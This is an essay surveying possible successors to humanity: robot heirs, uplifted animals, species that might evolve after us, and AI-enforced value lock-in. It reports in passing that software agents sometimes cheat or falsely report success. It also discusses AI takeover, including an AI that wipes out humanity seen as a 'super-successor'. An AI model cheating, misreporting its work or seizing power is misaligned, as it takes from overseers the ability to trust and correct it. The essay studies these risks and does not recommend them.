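In 1994 Moravec forecast four generations of "universal" robots. The first, between 2000 and 2010, would have the mind of a reptile and move about and handle objects in factories, offices and some homes. Robots of the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment, those of the 2020s would rehearse tasks in simulation, and those of the 2030s would reason like humans. He expected the last generation to run at 30 trillion instructions a second.

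The computing power arrived ahead of time, and a single AI processor now performs more arithmetic operations than that each second. Reasoning also came early, but manual skill did not. Moravec himself had explained that this might happen because evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly. By late 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities and robots move goods around warehouses, but nobody sells a robot that can reliably do ordinary household jobs, let alone those of a repair crew.

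Software agents are far ahead of robots. They can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, work in large teams, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. People still choose most of their goals and check their results, which matters because agents sometimes cheat or falsely report success. People also mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and replace the processors that burn out. No group of machines does all of this without people for even a year, and an AI left without human workers today would soon lose its electricity.

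Because of this dependence, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, doubt that an AI will soon supply its own energy, unless it can make high-performance robots from scratch. Removing the dependence may take ten years or a thousand, but either is very short compared with the habitability window.

### Heirs by design

The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça imagine people deliberately building machine successors because Earth is becoming uninhabitable for carbon-based life, slowly enough for people to prepare. They consider runaway climate change and incurable viruses as causes, long before the Sun becomes a danger. The brightening Sun would give far more warning than either.

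Lavazza and Vilaça think that humans collectively have absolute value because they are conscious and rational. They borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that a thing is important to the extent that it adds to the total value of the place it is in. If nothing outside Earth has value, life on Earth supplies all the value in the universe, and its end could be the end of all value. They conclude that if people cannot prevent their extinction, they should try to save part of what would be lost.

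In Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, the heirs would be humanoid robots that learn by imitation. The model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose owner wants her to study a sick girl so closely that she could take the girl's place. Lavazza and Vilaça reject uploading as too difficult. To copy a particular person, people would instead give a robot a large store of memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and software would extract habits and character from the person's history. Other robots would combine an average human psychology with selected traits. All of them would share some dispositions, including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a liking for the things people like.

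Since nobody could build billions of these robots, someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider the young, artists with a rich emotional life, old people with long experience, and moral heroes, and ask whether criminals should be excluded. They doubt that a population of gentle Klaras would do well, because a society sometimes needs toughness. Because voters would never agree on these questions, Lavazza and Vilaça propose entrusting the choice to a machine-learning system, trained under expert supervision to look for traits that would help the successors flourish. People could vote on whether to use it. The system would have to be explainable, fair, and reliable in situations outside its training data.

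An algorithm could help with part of this, because which mixture of personalities makes a stable society is a factual question that simulations might help answer. What counts as flourishing is not a factual question in the same way. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training the system to favour non-violence and helpfulness, so people would make the most contested choice before the algorithm started.

Lavazza and Vilaça expect the robots to lack consciousness, at least at first, and accept that such a world would keep only part of the value of ours. The robots could still behave morally and continue to gather knowledge. They might even restart life from simple chemicals and steer evolution back towards conscious beings, which would give the robots what Lavazza and Vilaça call "an instrumental value oriented to an intrinsic value". But if Earth had become uninhabitable for all carbon-based life,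 the robots would first have to repair the climate or find another planet, so this hope applies much better to extinction by a deadly virus than to a dying biosphere.

### Glannon, Erler and the replies

In a commentary, the philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether making such beings could produce value at all, and whether beings with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. He also questioned whether machines that could not go wrong would be superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, reply that the robots would be fallible and free to adapt to a changed environment, and that nobody could predict how they would develop. On the question of difference, they cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 took personality tests and played games measuring trust, fairness and cooperation, with results close to those of human participants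 from many countries. The experiment is good evidence that machines can pick up human dispositions from training, but it does not show whether anything in the machine feels trust or fairness, which was the harder part of Glannon's question. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that machine learning cannot guarantee better successors, because its standards would come from humans.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) first objects that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too readily. Erler argues that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing it, and that an AI that had turned against humanity might also destroy the plan for successors. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robot heirs might defeat such an AI. Erler replies that anyone able to build a safe network that strong would already have solved AI safety, and could use the network to save the humans.

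His other objection concerns consciousness. He grants that if memories and desires depend only on how a system functions, an unconscious robot might be psychologically continuous with a person, so some people could, oddly, survive human extinction. But few of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, aware of nothing, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If a life like that is worth little to the person living it, a planet of such lives may be worth little too. Erler thinks the argument works much better as a case for building conscious machines and finding out how to test for consciousness.

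In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that people can try to prevent extinction while preparing successors, just as they can take precautions against fire and also buy insurance. Unlike the small movement that would welcome replacement by AI, they do not want to hasten human extinction. They add that an AI built to rescue humanity could go wrong as easily as a robot heir. Their reply answers the charge of defeatism but not Erler's point about cost, since money spent on heirs is not available for prevention. The cost matters less over a very long period, because a civilisation with millions of years of warning could afford both.

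They concede more on consciousness. They suggest that successors might be hybrids, with silicon connected to brain organoids, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Living neurons might make consciousness more likely, but they need oxygen, sugar and a temperature close to the body's. A hybrid would therefore lose much of what suits machines to travel, and would need a small biosphere.

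### Heirs and usurpers

Machines might also replace people who did not want to be replaced. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even an AI that wiped out humanity could be a "super-successor", because humans had created and taught it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had both good and bad descendants. Erler finds this unlikely, because the AI in the usual scenarios is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a way nobody intended, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody would have designed it to have the qualities that were meant to make a successor worth having.

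The two kinds of machine would still have much in common. Today's AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so even a hostile machine would probably know our languages, science and history.

| What passes on | Machines built as heirs | Machines that take over |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What their makers teach them | Whatever they learned before the takeover, and choose to keep |
| Character and goals | Traits that people, or their algorithm, selected | Goals from training, perhaps in a form nobody intended |
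| Memories of individuals | Recorded on purpose in some of the robots | Archives, if the machines preserve them |
| Genes | None, unless people store the sequences | None, unless the machines store them |

Knowledge alone would do little to make machines humanity's heirs, since someone could know everything about the Romans without caring about anything the Romans cared about. Heirs differ from usurpers mostly in their goals, and also in that people agreed to the handover. The difference is clearest at the beginning and depends on how well the training worked, because badly trained heirs could turn out much like usurpers.

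Moravec imagined a future that fits neither description neatly. On Earth, voters would live on taxes from robot companies, whose minds would have human law built into them, and robots would never get the vote. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave the planet with a severance payment. In space these "Exes" would meet others that had begun as robot divisions of companies that later went bankrupt, and whose built-in laws no longer had much to apply to. The two kinds would trade designs and even parts of their personalities until it was hard to tell which had begun as people and which as companies. Moravec expected both to remain fairly decent, because in a society of immortals a bad reputation would last for ever, but he also expected those that fell behind to be eaten.

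## Uplifted animals and species that evolve after us

Machine successors would exist because of people but would not descend from them. The same would be true of an animal species that people had raised to human-like intelligence, though it would breathe, eat and breed as we do. We would have played no part in the rise of a species that became intelligent after we were gone, except perhaps by leaving room for it.

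### The case for uplift

The idea is older than the word "uplift", which comes from David Brin's novels, a series that began in 1980. Dvorsky (2009), in *What is "Uplift?"*, names two early versions: H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), in which a surgeon reshapes animals into something like men, and Stapledon's *Sirius* (1944), about a sheepdog with a human-level mind. In Brin's galaxy, nearly every intelligent species owes its mind to an older one and must serve it for 100,000 years in return. Humans have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins and treat them much better. Vice's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?* reports that Brin thinks real animals are crowded under a "glass ceiling" of intelligence that only humans have broken through.

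The Canadian futurist George Dvorsky argues that uplift will be a duty once it is possible. *All Together Now* (Dvorsky, 2021), which first circulated in 2006, uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their class, talents or temperament. He thought they would guard against the worst position they might end up in. Dvorsky adds that they should not know their species either. He thinks anyone who might turn out to be an ape or a dolphin in a world run by humans would want the rules to include a right to uplift.

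Dvorsky also uses Rawls's veil to answer the objection about consent. No one can explain uplift to a dolphin, so he argues that people must decide for it, as parents do for infants. They should do so by asking what the dolphin would choose behind the veil. As a practical check, he suggests uplifting a few individuals first and asking them whether the change was worth it.

Neither answer is very strong. Someone who might be born a dolphin would first want clean seas and no fishing nets, which would make the worst outcome much less bad without altering any dolphins. Critics have told Dvorsky that, under Rawls's theory, we should let animals be happy as animals. He replies that this stops being just once a good exists that animals lack, but that assumes human-like reasoning is good for a dolphin, which is the point in dispute. The uplifted volunteers would judge with their new minds, and the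 animals that died in failed attempts could not be asked.

He also considers whether uplift would destroy the animal it was meant to help. He thinks it would not, as long as the animal kept its memories, much as an adult remembers being a child. This argument could apply to an adult animal, but not to an edited embryo, which has no earlier self to remember.

Sarah Chan makes a more careful claim in *Should we enhance animals?* (2009), arguing that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. The argument doesn't bind people who deny that enhancing humans can be an obligation. In *Does a Fish Need a Bicycle?* (2011), Chan and the philosopher John Harris add that debates about animal research have concentrated on preventing suffering and neglected how research might benefit the animals themselves. That concern could justify vaccinating wild apes much more easily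 than giving them language.

The most common objection is that uplift remakes other creatures in our image. A blogger at Futurismic argued, against Dvorsky, that it is more self-centred to treat the human mind as something every animal would want than to leave animals as they are. Asked why we would not give apes our gifts, the blogger answered, "Because they are not us." In his defence, Dvorsky says he values intelligence in any body and wants humans to change too. But he also suggests thinking of apes as disabled humans, which rather supports the blogger's objection.

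First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012) asks how uplift could benefit an entire species when nobody is going to treat countless millions of animals. Breeders could start with a few dozen chimpanzees and let them multiply, but the wild chimpanzees would remain unchanged. Uplift would then add a new species without improving the lives of the original one.

### Human genes and human cells in animal brains

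Researchers have put human genes into animals to learn how the human brain evolved, not to uplift the animals. The best known is ARHGAP11B, which arose in our line after it split from the chimpanzees' and makes the stem cells that build the cortex multiply. In 2020 Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden and colleagues in Japan added it to the embryos of marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are nearly smooth. They examined the fetuses at 101 days, about 50 days before they were due, and found a larger cortex that had begun to fold. The team ended the pregnancies because they did not know what the gene would do to a monkey after birth. Mice with the same gene have grown to adulthood with a larger cortex and more flexible memory.

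Bing Su's group in Kunming did let its monkeys live. In 2019 it reported on eleven rhesus monkeys carrying copies of the human version of MCPH1, another gene involved in brain growth. Only five survived to be tested, which suggests that early attempts at uplift could kill many animals. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly, as children's do, but were no bigger than those of ordinary monkeys. The survivors did better than ordinary monkeys on a test of short-term memory, though five animals are too few to show much about memory.

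Two mouse experiments from 2025 changed much less DNA. A team at Duke University replaced the mouse version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls a growth gene, with the human version, and the mice's brains grew about 6.5% larger. At Rockefeller University, Robert Darnell's group changed a single amino acid in the protein NOVA1 to the form that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked. The pups then squeaked differently when calling to their mothers.

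Other groups transplant whole cells. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford put clusters of human brain cells into newborn rats, where they grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. The human neurons fired when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team then trained rats to lick for water when a light activated the human cells, which showed that the cells could influence behaviour. The rats did not become noticeably cleverer.

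These experiments are a very long way from giving an animal language. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, and each of the gene experiments changed one gene or less. Most of the 35 million differences probably do nothing, but nobody knows which ones matter. Repeating the 6.5% gain nineteen or twenty times would bring a chimpanzee-sized brain, around 400 grams, up to the size of ours. Even that might not be enough, since elephants have brains more than three times as heavy as ours and no technology.

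Teaching animals without changing their biology has gone further. Dvorsky describes eight bonobos that moved into an 18-room house in Iowa in 2005 and communicated through touch screens with more than 250 symbols. One could answer questions at about the level of a three-year-old child. But the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the bonobos did not grasp syntax, consider the past or future, or actively teach one another. A species needs roughly those abilities to build up knowledge over generations, and no inserted gene has supplied any of them.

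Some advisers on this research want it to stop well before that point. Thomas Baldwin, a philosopher at York, recommended a "Great Ape Test" when Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences reported on the subject in 2011. According to *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris*, he said that researchers should hold off if modified monkeys began to acquire abilities like a chimpanzee's. Erler, who questioned the value of unconscious robot heirs, argues that a transplanted animal could reach full moral status sooner than sceptics think, because the sceptics' standard for that status is implausibly high. Uplift would require societies to abandon Baldwin's rule, but some probably would over a billion years.

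### Carter's argument

If people left no successors, another technological species might still evolve on Earth. The main reason to doubt this comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. Evolution is largely independent of how a star ages, so there was no reason to expect the two timescales to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared early. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it never appears on most planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does.

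He explained the long wait by supposing that evolution has to pass through several "hard" steps in order. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper of his, defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the time allowed. If each of n steps has a small constant chance of happening each year, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets that complete them within a window of length T, the last step comes on average at:

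t = T × n / (n + 1)

That leaves T / (n + 1) still to run, so dividing the time used by the time left gives n. Carter first assumed that life on Earth would last as long as the Sun, with about half the time gone, which suggests one step, or perhaps two. If about 4.4 billion years have passed since the first oceans and one billion remain, n is four or five. If 1.86 billion years remain, the top of the forecast by Graham and colleagues, n falls to between two and three, and they infer that there were fewer hard steps behind us than earlier estimates implied. The inference is sound but weak, because one planet cannot fix n precisely and a model with twelve steps still fits the dates fairly well. A smaller number of steps also does not show how hard each one was.

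Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated how long a fixed set of four evolutionary steps would take on an average planet. They dated life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sex to 1.2 billion and intelligence to the present. They began by treating every order of magnitude for the time each step takes as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years. They also corrected for the fact that only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to do the calculation.

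When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took life, complex cells and intelligence as the three steps, only 0.2% of the final probability went to rates that would give an Earth-like planet a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. But they acknowledge that the dates fit a wait of a thousand billion years as well as a wait of a billion billion, so the starting assumptions determine how much weight the extreme values get. To put a tenth of the probability on rates giving a better than 10% chance, they would have had to rule out in advance any wait longer than about 40 billion years, an assumption they consider unreasonable.

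### Starting again from what is left

These odds cover the whole journey from lifeless chemistry to people. A species that followed us would start with most of it done, because bacteria, complex cells, sex and animals with brains would probably survive whatever killed us. Suppose that only one step remained, with an expected wait of β, and that the animals had a time w left in which to take it. The chance that it would happen is:

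P = 1 − e^(−w/β)

The table uses 250 million years, the earliest that mammals might lose most of their habitat, and 900 million years, the time land animals have left in Kaiho's forecast.

| Expected wait for the last step | Chance within 250 Myr | Chance within 900 Myr |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Myr | 57% | 95% |
| 1 Gyr | 22% | 59% |
| 10 Gyr | 2.5% | 9% |
| 100 Gyr | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| 1 million Gyr | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

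Our own existence cannot tell us which row is right, because we would be here to ask in every one of them.

The evidence has to come from other animals. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) use it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* to argue that there may have been no hard steps. They accept that the five usual candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) each seem to have happened once, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years, much as Carter's model predicts. But a step may look unique when it was not, because other lineages that made it died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or because the first group to succeed took all the available space.

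Their best example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in a photosynthetic bacterium some 90 to 140 million years ago and now lives off it. The ancestors of plants did much the same over a billion years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed it if it had lived and died out a billion years ago.

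Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, and oxygen has reliably been that high for only about 400 million years, so humans could have lived on Earth for just the last 9% of its history. If intelligence evolved soon after it became possible, Carter's puzzle disappears. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their own model in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen. In that version, fast rates became more likely, but over 60% of the probability stayed on rates that would produce intelligence less than once in 10¹² attempts.

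For a successor species, though, the argument about available space matters more. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by driving out rival hominins, and perhaps other primates that might have followed. If so, our disappearance would remove that obstacle. The need for fire would still limit the time available, since open flames need oxygen at about 88% of today's level. As oxygen declined, a species that depended on fire would lose it while many animals could still breathe.

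### Crows, octopuses and language

Ordinary cleverness is not a hard step, since several kinds of animal have evolved it independently. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, although birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Octopuses also use tools, and our last common ancestor with them was probably a tiny marine worm. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher human mental ability that lacks some precursor in other species.

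Intelligence alone does not produce technology. Octopuses usually die before their young can learn from them, and dolphins have neither hands nor fire. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for at least 4,300 years without making much better tools. The difference may be language, which lets each generation add to what the last one knew. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) counts symbolic language, like the genetic code, among evolution's bottlenecks. Linguists disagree about how language began. If it evolved through many small improvements, each useful in itself, as eyes did some forty times, another species could plausibly evolve it too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a less hopeful possibility, in which grammar appeared only when several gene variants, each useless alone, happened to come together.

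South America and Australia were largely isolated for tens of millions of years, and neither evolved a technological species of its own. This is rough evidence against a very short wait for such a species, but the isolation was too brief to rule out a wait of several hundred million years. The biologist Ernst Mayr concluded more strongly that such species are very unlikely to evolve, because only one of the roughly fifty billion species he thought had ever lived built a civilisation. However, most of those species were never candidates, and the first to succeed may have prevented others from doing so.

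### What the end of humanity would leave behind

The odds also depend on how humans died out. A virus that killed only people would leave promising relatives if the endangered apes recovered, since our line took 6 or 7 million years to evolve from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. Small mammals that survived an asteroid impact would probably need longer, since our ancestors took 66 million years after the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. If only single-celled life survived, evolving a species like us would take at least 600 million years at our pace, which is most of the time left for animals. These times come from a line that succeeded, so they are probably shorter than average.

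Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include disasters that undo a step. If disasters hit complex life harder than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present, and the last 500 million years may contain some that nobody has counted. In that case, a severe mass extinction would undo several of these unlikely steps at once.

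A successor would also find that we had burned the easiest coal and oil. This would seriously handicap a species that arose within ten million years, but it would matter much less after a hundred million, because buried plants would have formed new coal by then. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, and Brazil still uses it on an industrial scale. Late in the window the shortage would be worse, because C3 plants, including most trees, would probably have died out, and most of the wood and plant matter that could form new coal would be gone too.

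Intelligence like ours may not be the usual endpoint of a biosphere's evolution. Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022), in *Gaia as Solaris*, take their example from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), in which an ocean covering a whole planet behaves as one living and perhaps thinking thing. They propose that a biosphere's feedbacks could tighten until its ecosystems worked like the organs of a body. The standard objection is that any lineage that took the benefits without contributing would spread. They answer that biospheres full of such cheats may go extinct more often, and that cheating may only be able to start during a limited period. Nobody has observed a planet like this. Parasites have flourished on Earth for most of four billion years, so any chance of a Solaris here has probably passed.

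### Born on Earth, but not of us

All of these beings would be native to Earth, but none would have human parents. Uplifted chimpanzees would be the closest to us, because people could teach them our languages and history. Their descent would also be less clear-cut. If technicians replaced every part of a chimpanzee embryo's genome that differs from ours with the human version, the result would be a human being with chimpanzee parents. A chimpanzee with only some of those changes would be partly human, in roughly the way that people with some Neanderthal DNA are partly Neanderthal.

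A species that evolved after our extinction would have no such link. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2009 that another intelligent species might take our place, but that its fate "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". Elsewhere, though, he uses the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" to define humanity, and that phrase seems to include such a species.

Descent can matter even when nothing else differs. Stapledon's Tenth Men evolved from rabbit-like creatures that had human ancestors. A people descended from ordinary rabbits could have the same fingers and appetite for glory, and know just as little about us, but they would have no human ancestors.

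## Whether design can stop change over hundreds of millions of years

Successors of any kind would have hundreds of millions of years to turn into something else. An unmanaged human line would mutate and probably split many times in that period, because nobody would control what each generation passed on to the next. A technological civilisation could control this by correcting each child's genome against a stored copy. It might also store and enforce its values, and then even a billion years need not change anything its rulers wanted to keep.

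Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for this in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any mental work a person can. They call a feature of society locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, has narrowed to a few possibilities. If one country won permanent power, that could count as lock-in even if its government kept changing. Most of the debate is about a stricter kind of lock-in, in which values or institutions stay fixed for an extremely long time.

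### How a constitution could outlast its makers

The argument starts with how values are stored. People have never managed to write down everything they value, and later generations have had to interpret what they did write. But the numbers that make up an AI model determine how it would decide cases that no text covers, so saving the model also saves its judgement.

Digital copies can be exact. Computers add redundant data to a file to find and repair errors, and if copies are kept in many places, no single fire or war can destroy them all. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts this part of the argument. It contrasts this with North Korea, where the regime tried to keep its ideology intact, but successive leaders differed in personality, health and competence.

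Stored values have no effect unless something enforces them. In a scenario the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a government writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and makes every military and police robot obey the constitution and defer to that AGI in disputes. The AIs that do this work will keep learning, which might shift their goals, so the government periodically reloads the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

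The remaining threat to such an arrangement comes from outside it. A single world power would have no rivals on Earth, and several powers could bind themselves by treaty if each could inspect the others' AIs. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then end the arrangement.

### What error correction covers

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about storage. Suppose that each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one in a thousand chance of corruption per year. Once a year a computer compares all n copies and resets them to the majority value. The majority is wrong only if at least k = (n + 1)/2 copies fail in the same year, so the expected number of failures over Y years is about:

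E = Y × C(n, k) × pᵏ

Suppose each copy of a bit has a 0.001 chance of failing in any given year. With three copies, a majority vote fails when two fail in the same year, which happens about once in 330,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*. Over 250 million years the vote would fail about 750 times, leaving the bit as likely to be wrong as right. With eleven copies, six have to fail in the same year, and the expected number of failures over the same period drops to about 10⁻⁷.

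| Copies | Expected failures per bit in 250 Myr | Wrong bits at the end in a one-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | About half of them |
| 7 | 0.009 | 70 billion |
| 11 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 900,000 |
| 21 | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | Almost certainly none |

A large AI model would fill such a file. Eleven copies would not be enough to keep it free of errors, but 21 would, and any civilisation that could build the model could also store 21 copies of it.

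The repairs have to be frequent. If the eleven copies voted only once a century, each would have almost a 10% chance of corruption between votes, and a bit would fail more than 500 times. Copies spread among the stars would escape any local disaster, but each vote would take years, so they would have to be more numerous or more durable.

The formula also assumes that copies fail independently, but some of the worst failures would hit them all at once. Every copy might depend on the same faulty software, including the program that counts the votes. If a shared fault struck once in a million years on average, it would strike about 250 times in 250 million years, however many copies there were. An even chance of avoiding it for that whole period requires an average rate of about one strike in 360 million years.

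Voting can help an attacker too. If someone secretly altered six of the eleven copies, the repair program would overwrite the five good ones.

A harder problem is deciding what the stored instructions mean. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* explains that if a computer's parts fail rarely enough, error correction can bring its mistakes very close to zero with moderate extra work, but that in a mind like ours it is unclear what counts as an error. A flipped bit can be checked against the original, but a judge who reads an old law in a new way may be making a mistake, or may be correctly applying the law to something its writers never saw. After 250 million years, MacAskill's reloaded AGI would have to rule on technologies, and perhaps on kinds of being, that did not exist when its makers saved it. It would have to learn about them first, and that learning might change it, just as learning might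 have changed the AIs it is supposed to check.

Storage does not prevent deliberate change either. Whoever controls the copies can rewrite them all, and error correction will then preserve the new version as faithfully as it preserved the old. Formation Research suggests exploiting this weakness by making a ruling AI restart at regular intervals, so that others get a chance to take back control. It also suggests adding random noise to the AI's weights, but admits that this would probably make the AI worse at everything else.

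### Escape velocity and its critics

Besides stored constitutions, MacAskill considers other ways to keep values from changing. Death has always limited how long one person's values could rule, but people who lived as software, or whose bodies did not age, could escape that limit. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers who did die could design successors who agreed with them, and citizens who would never want to rebel. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself unable to doubt his faith.

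A regime would not need all of this at the start. In the Forethought essay, a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, reaching what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty-five such terms, each twice as long as the last, would cover 250 million years. If each term had a 99% chance of leading to the next, the regime would have about a 78% chance of lasting that long, but at 90% its chance would be about 7%. The idea depends on each term being about as safe as the one before, despite being twice as long.

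MacAskill expects this to be possible because the usual causes of upheaval would run out. Once people had invented everything there was to invent, no new technology could upset the existing order. Star systems might also be so much easier to defend than to conquer that whoever settled them first could keep them. One reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more simply that values and institutions change largely because technology, economies and populations do, and that those changes will slow down.

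The economist Robin Hanson had already criticised an earlier version of the argument, which MacAskill made in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, but it changes and "rots". Immortality is therefore not enough to lock in values. One power would also have to take over the world, and Hanson thinks MacAskill greatly overestimates the chance of this. Even that power would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. MacAskill can hardly dismiss them, because he estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no intelligence survived on Earth.

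Hanson's examples show that lasting for ever does not keep values stable, but they are weaker evidence against a scheme designed to remove the causes of change. Firms change because their staff, customers and competitors do, and a ruling AI might have none of these. The software example is more worrying, because an old program usually stops working when the systems around it have changed, even though its code is intact. A constitution could fail in the same way.

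Even Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, wrote on Cold Takes that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy", though he still found lock-in plausible. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) argues that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions that keep many cultures going side by side. This is a good objection, since an AI that could enforce a single creed could presumably also enforce a ban on imposing one.

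On LessWrong, another forum, a commenter replied to the same summary that designing new beings and editing oneself would work like faster evolution. The commenter expected some people to fix their values permanently and lose to those who could still change. This is true only if the two groups have to compete, and competition would be hardest to prevent in space.

### Selection among settlers

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony begins with one "seed" ship, gathers resources for a while and then launches more seeds, most of which dust or breakdowns will destroy. The number of new colonies that one colony produces, as long as there are free stars, is:

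G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds by the time it launches them, C is the amount needed to make one seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could launch a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and still maintain their numbers while pulling ahead to become the new front. The process stops only when the colonists at the front are moving as fast as they can and each colony just replaces itself, so that G equals 1. If A were 1,000, each colony would then launch 1,000 seeds, and one would survive.

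Even if the first settlers wanted none of this, the descendants of whoever put speed first would eventually hold the front. Most would race on and leave large resources unused behind them. Hanson's result requires that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars. Hanson (2008) later wrote that settlers' characters would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A strong common government could therefore prevent the race if it acted before the settlers were out of reach.

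Shulman, one of the three proponents of lock-in, replied on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He compared "Locusts", who care only about spreading, with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians could also put spreading first, and turn to creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could. Their ships would carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. A wave of ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 250 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. On Shulman's figure, the Eudaimonians would arrive about two hours after the Locusts.

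Selection could act on a handicap that small only if the race went on for ever, and it can't, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Hanson agreed in the comments that the strategy could work, but said it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

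Shulman's reply works for values that put settlers at almost no disadvantage, but not for a wish to travel in a human body. Settlers who crossed space as living people would need shielding and air, which would slow them by far more than a trillionth, so competition at the frontier would favour machines even if every competitor had started out human.

### Distance, drift and staying at home

The speed of light would separate settlers even if they never competed. Someone who sent a question to Proxima Centauri would wait more than eight years for an answer. Across the Galaxy the wait would be about 200,000 years, two thirds of the time our species has existed. Another reader on LessWrong concludes that no single culture could last across many star systems. Settlers could not maintain one by talking to each other, but identical, error-corrected instructions might keep them alike. They would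 diverge when they met something the instructions did not cover, because the settlers in each system would have to interpret the instructions alone.

Distance would also protect each system from the others. If MacAskill is right that defenders would have the advantage, there could be many small civilisations, each with fixed values that no outsider could overturn.

Cultures can also drift without rivals, because a custom can spread without being useful, as a neutral mutation can. Hanson, quoted on Overcoming Bias, has written of a "cultural debt" that builds up as behaviour outside industry becomes increasingly maladaptive. If he is right, wealth and safety do not stop a culture from changing and may let harmful changes continue for longer.

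Competition at the frontier matters only if advanced civilisations expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, doubts that they usually do. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads without limit, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and improves its efficiency. He argues that natural selection gave living things the urge to fill all available space, but that minds able to copy themselves at will, with no genes to pass on and no serious rivals, would have no reason to keep it. The Sun's death would not force them out either, because stars turn less than 1% of their mass into energy and the gravity of a remnant such as a black hole could supply at least ten times as much. He adds that empires tend to cost more than they earn, would destroy alien biospheres, and would need armies that could be turned against their own citizens.

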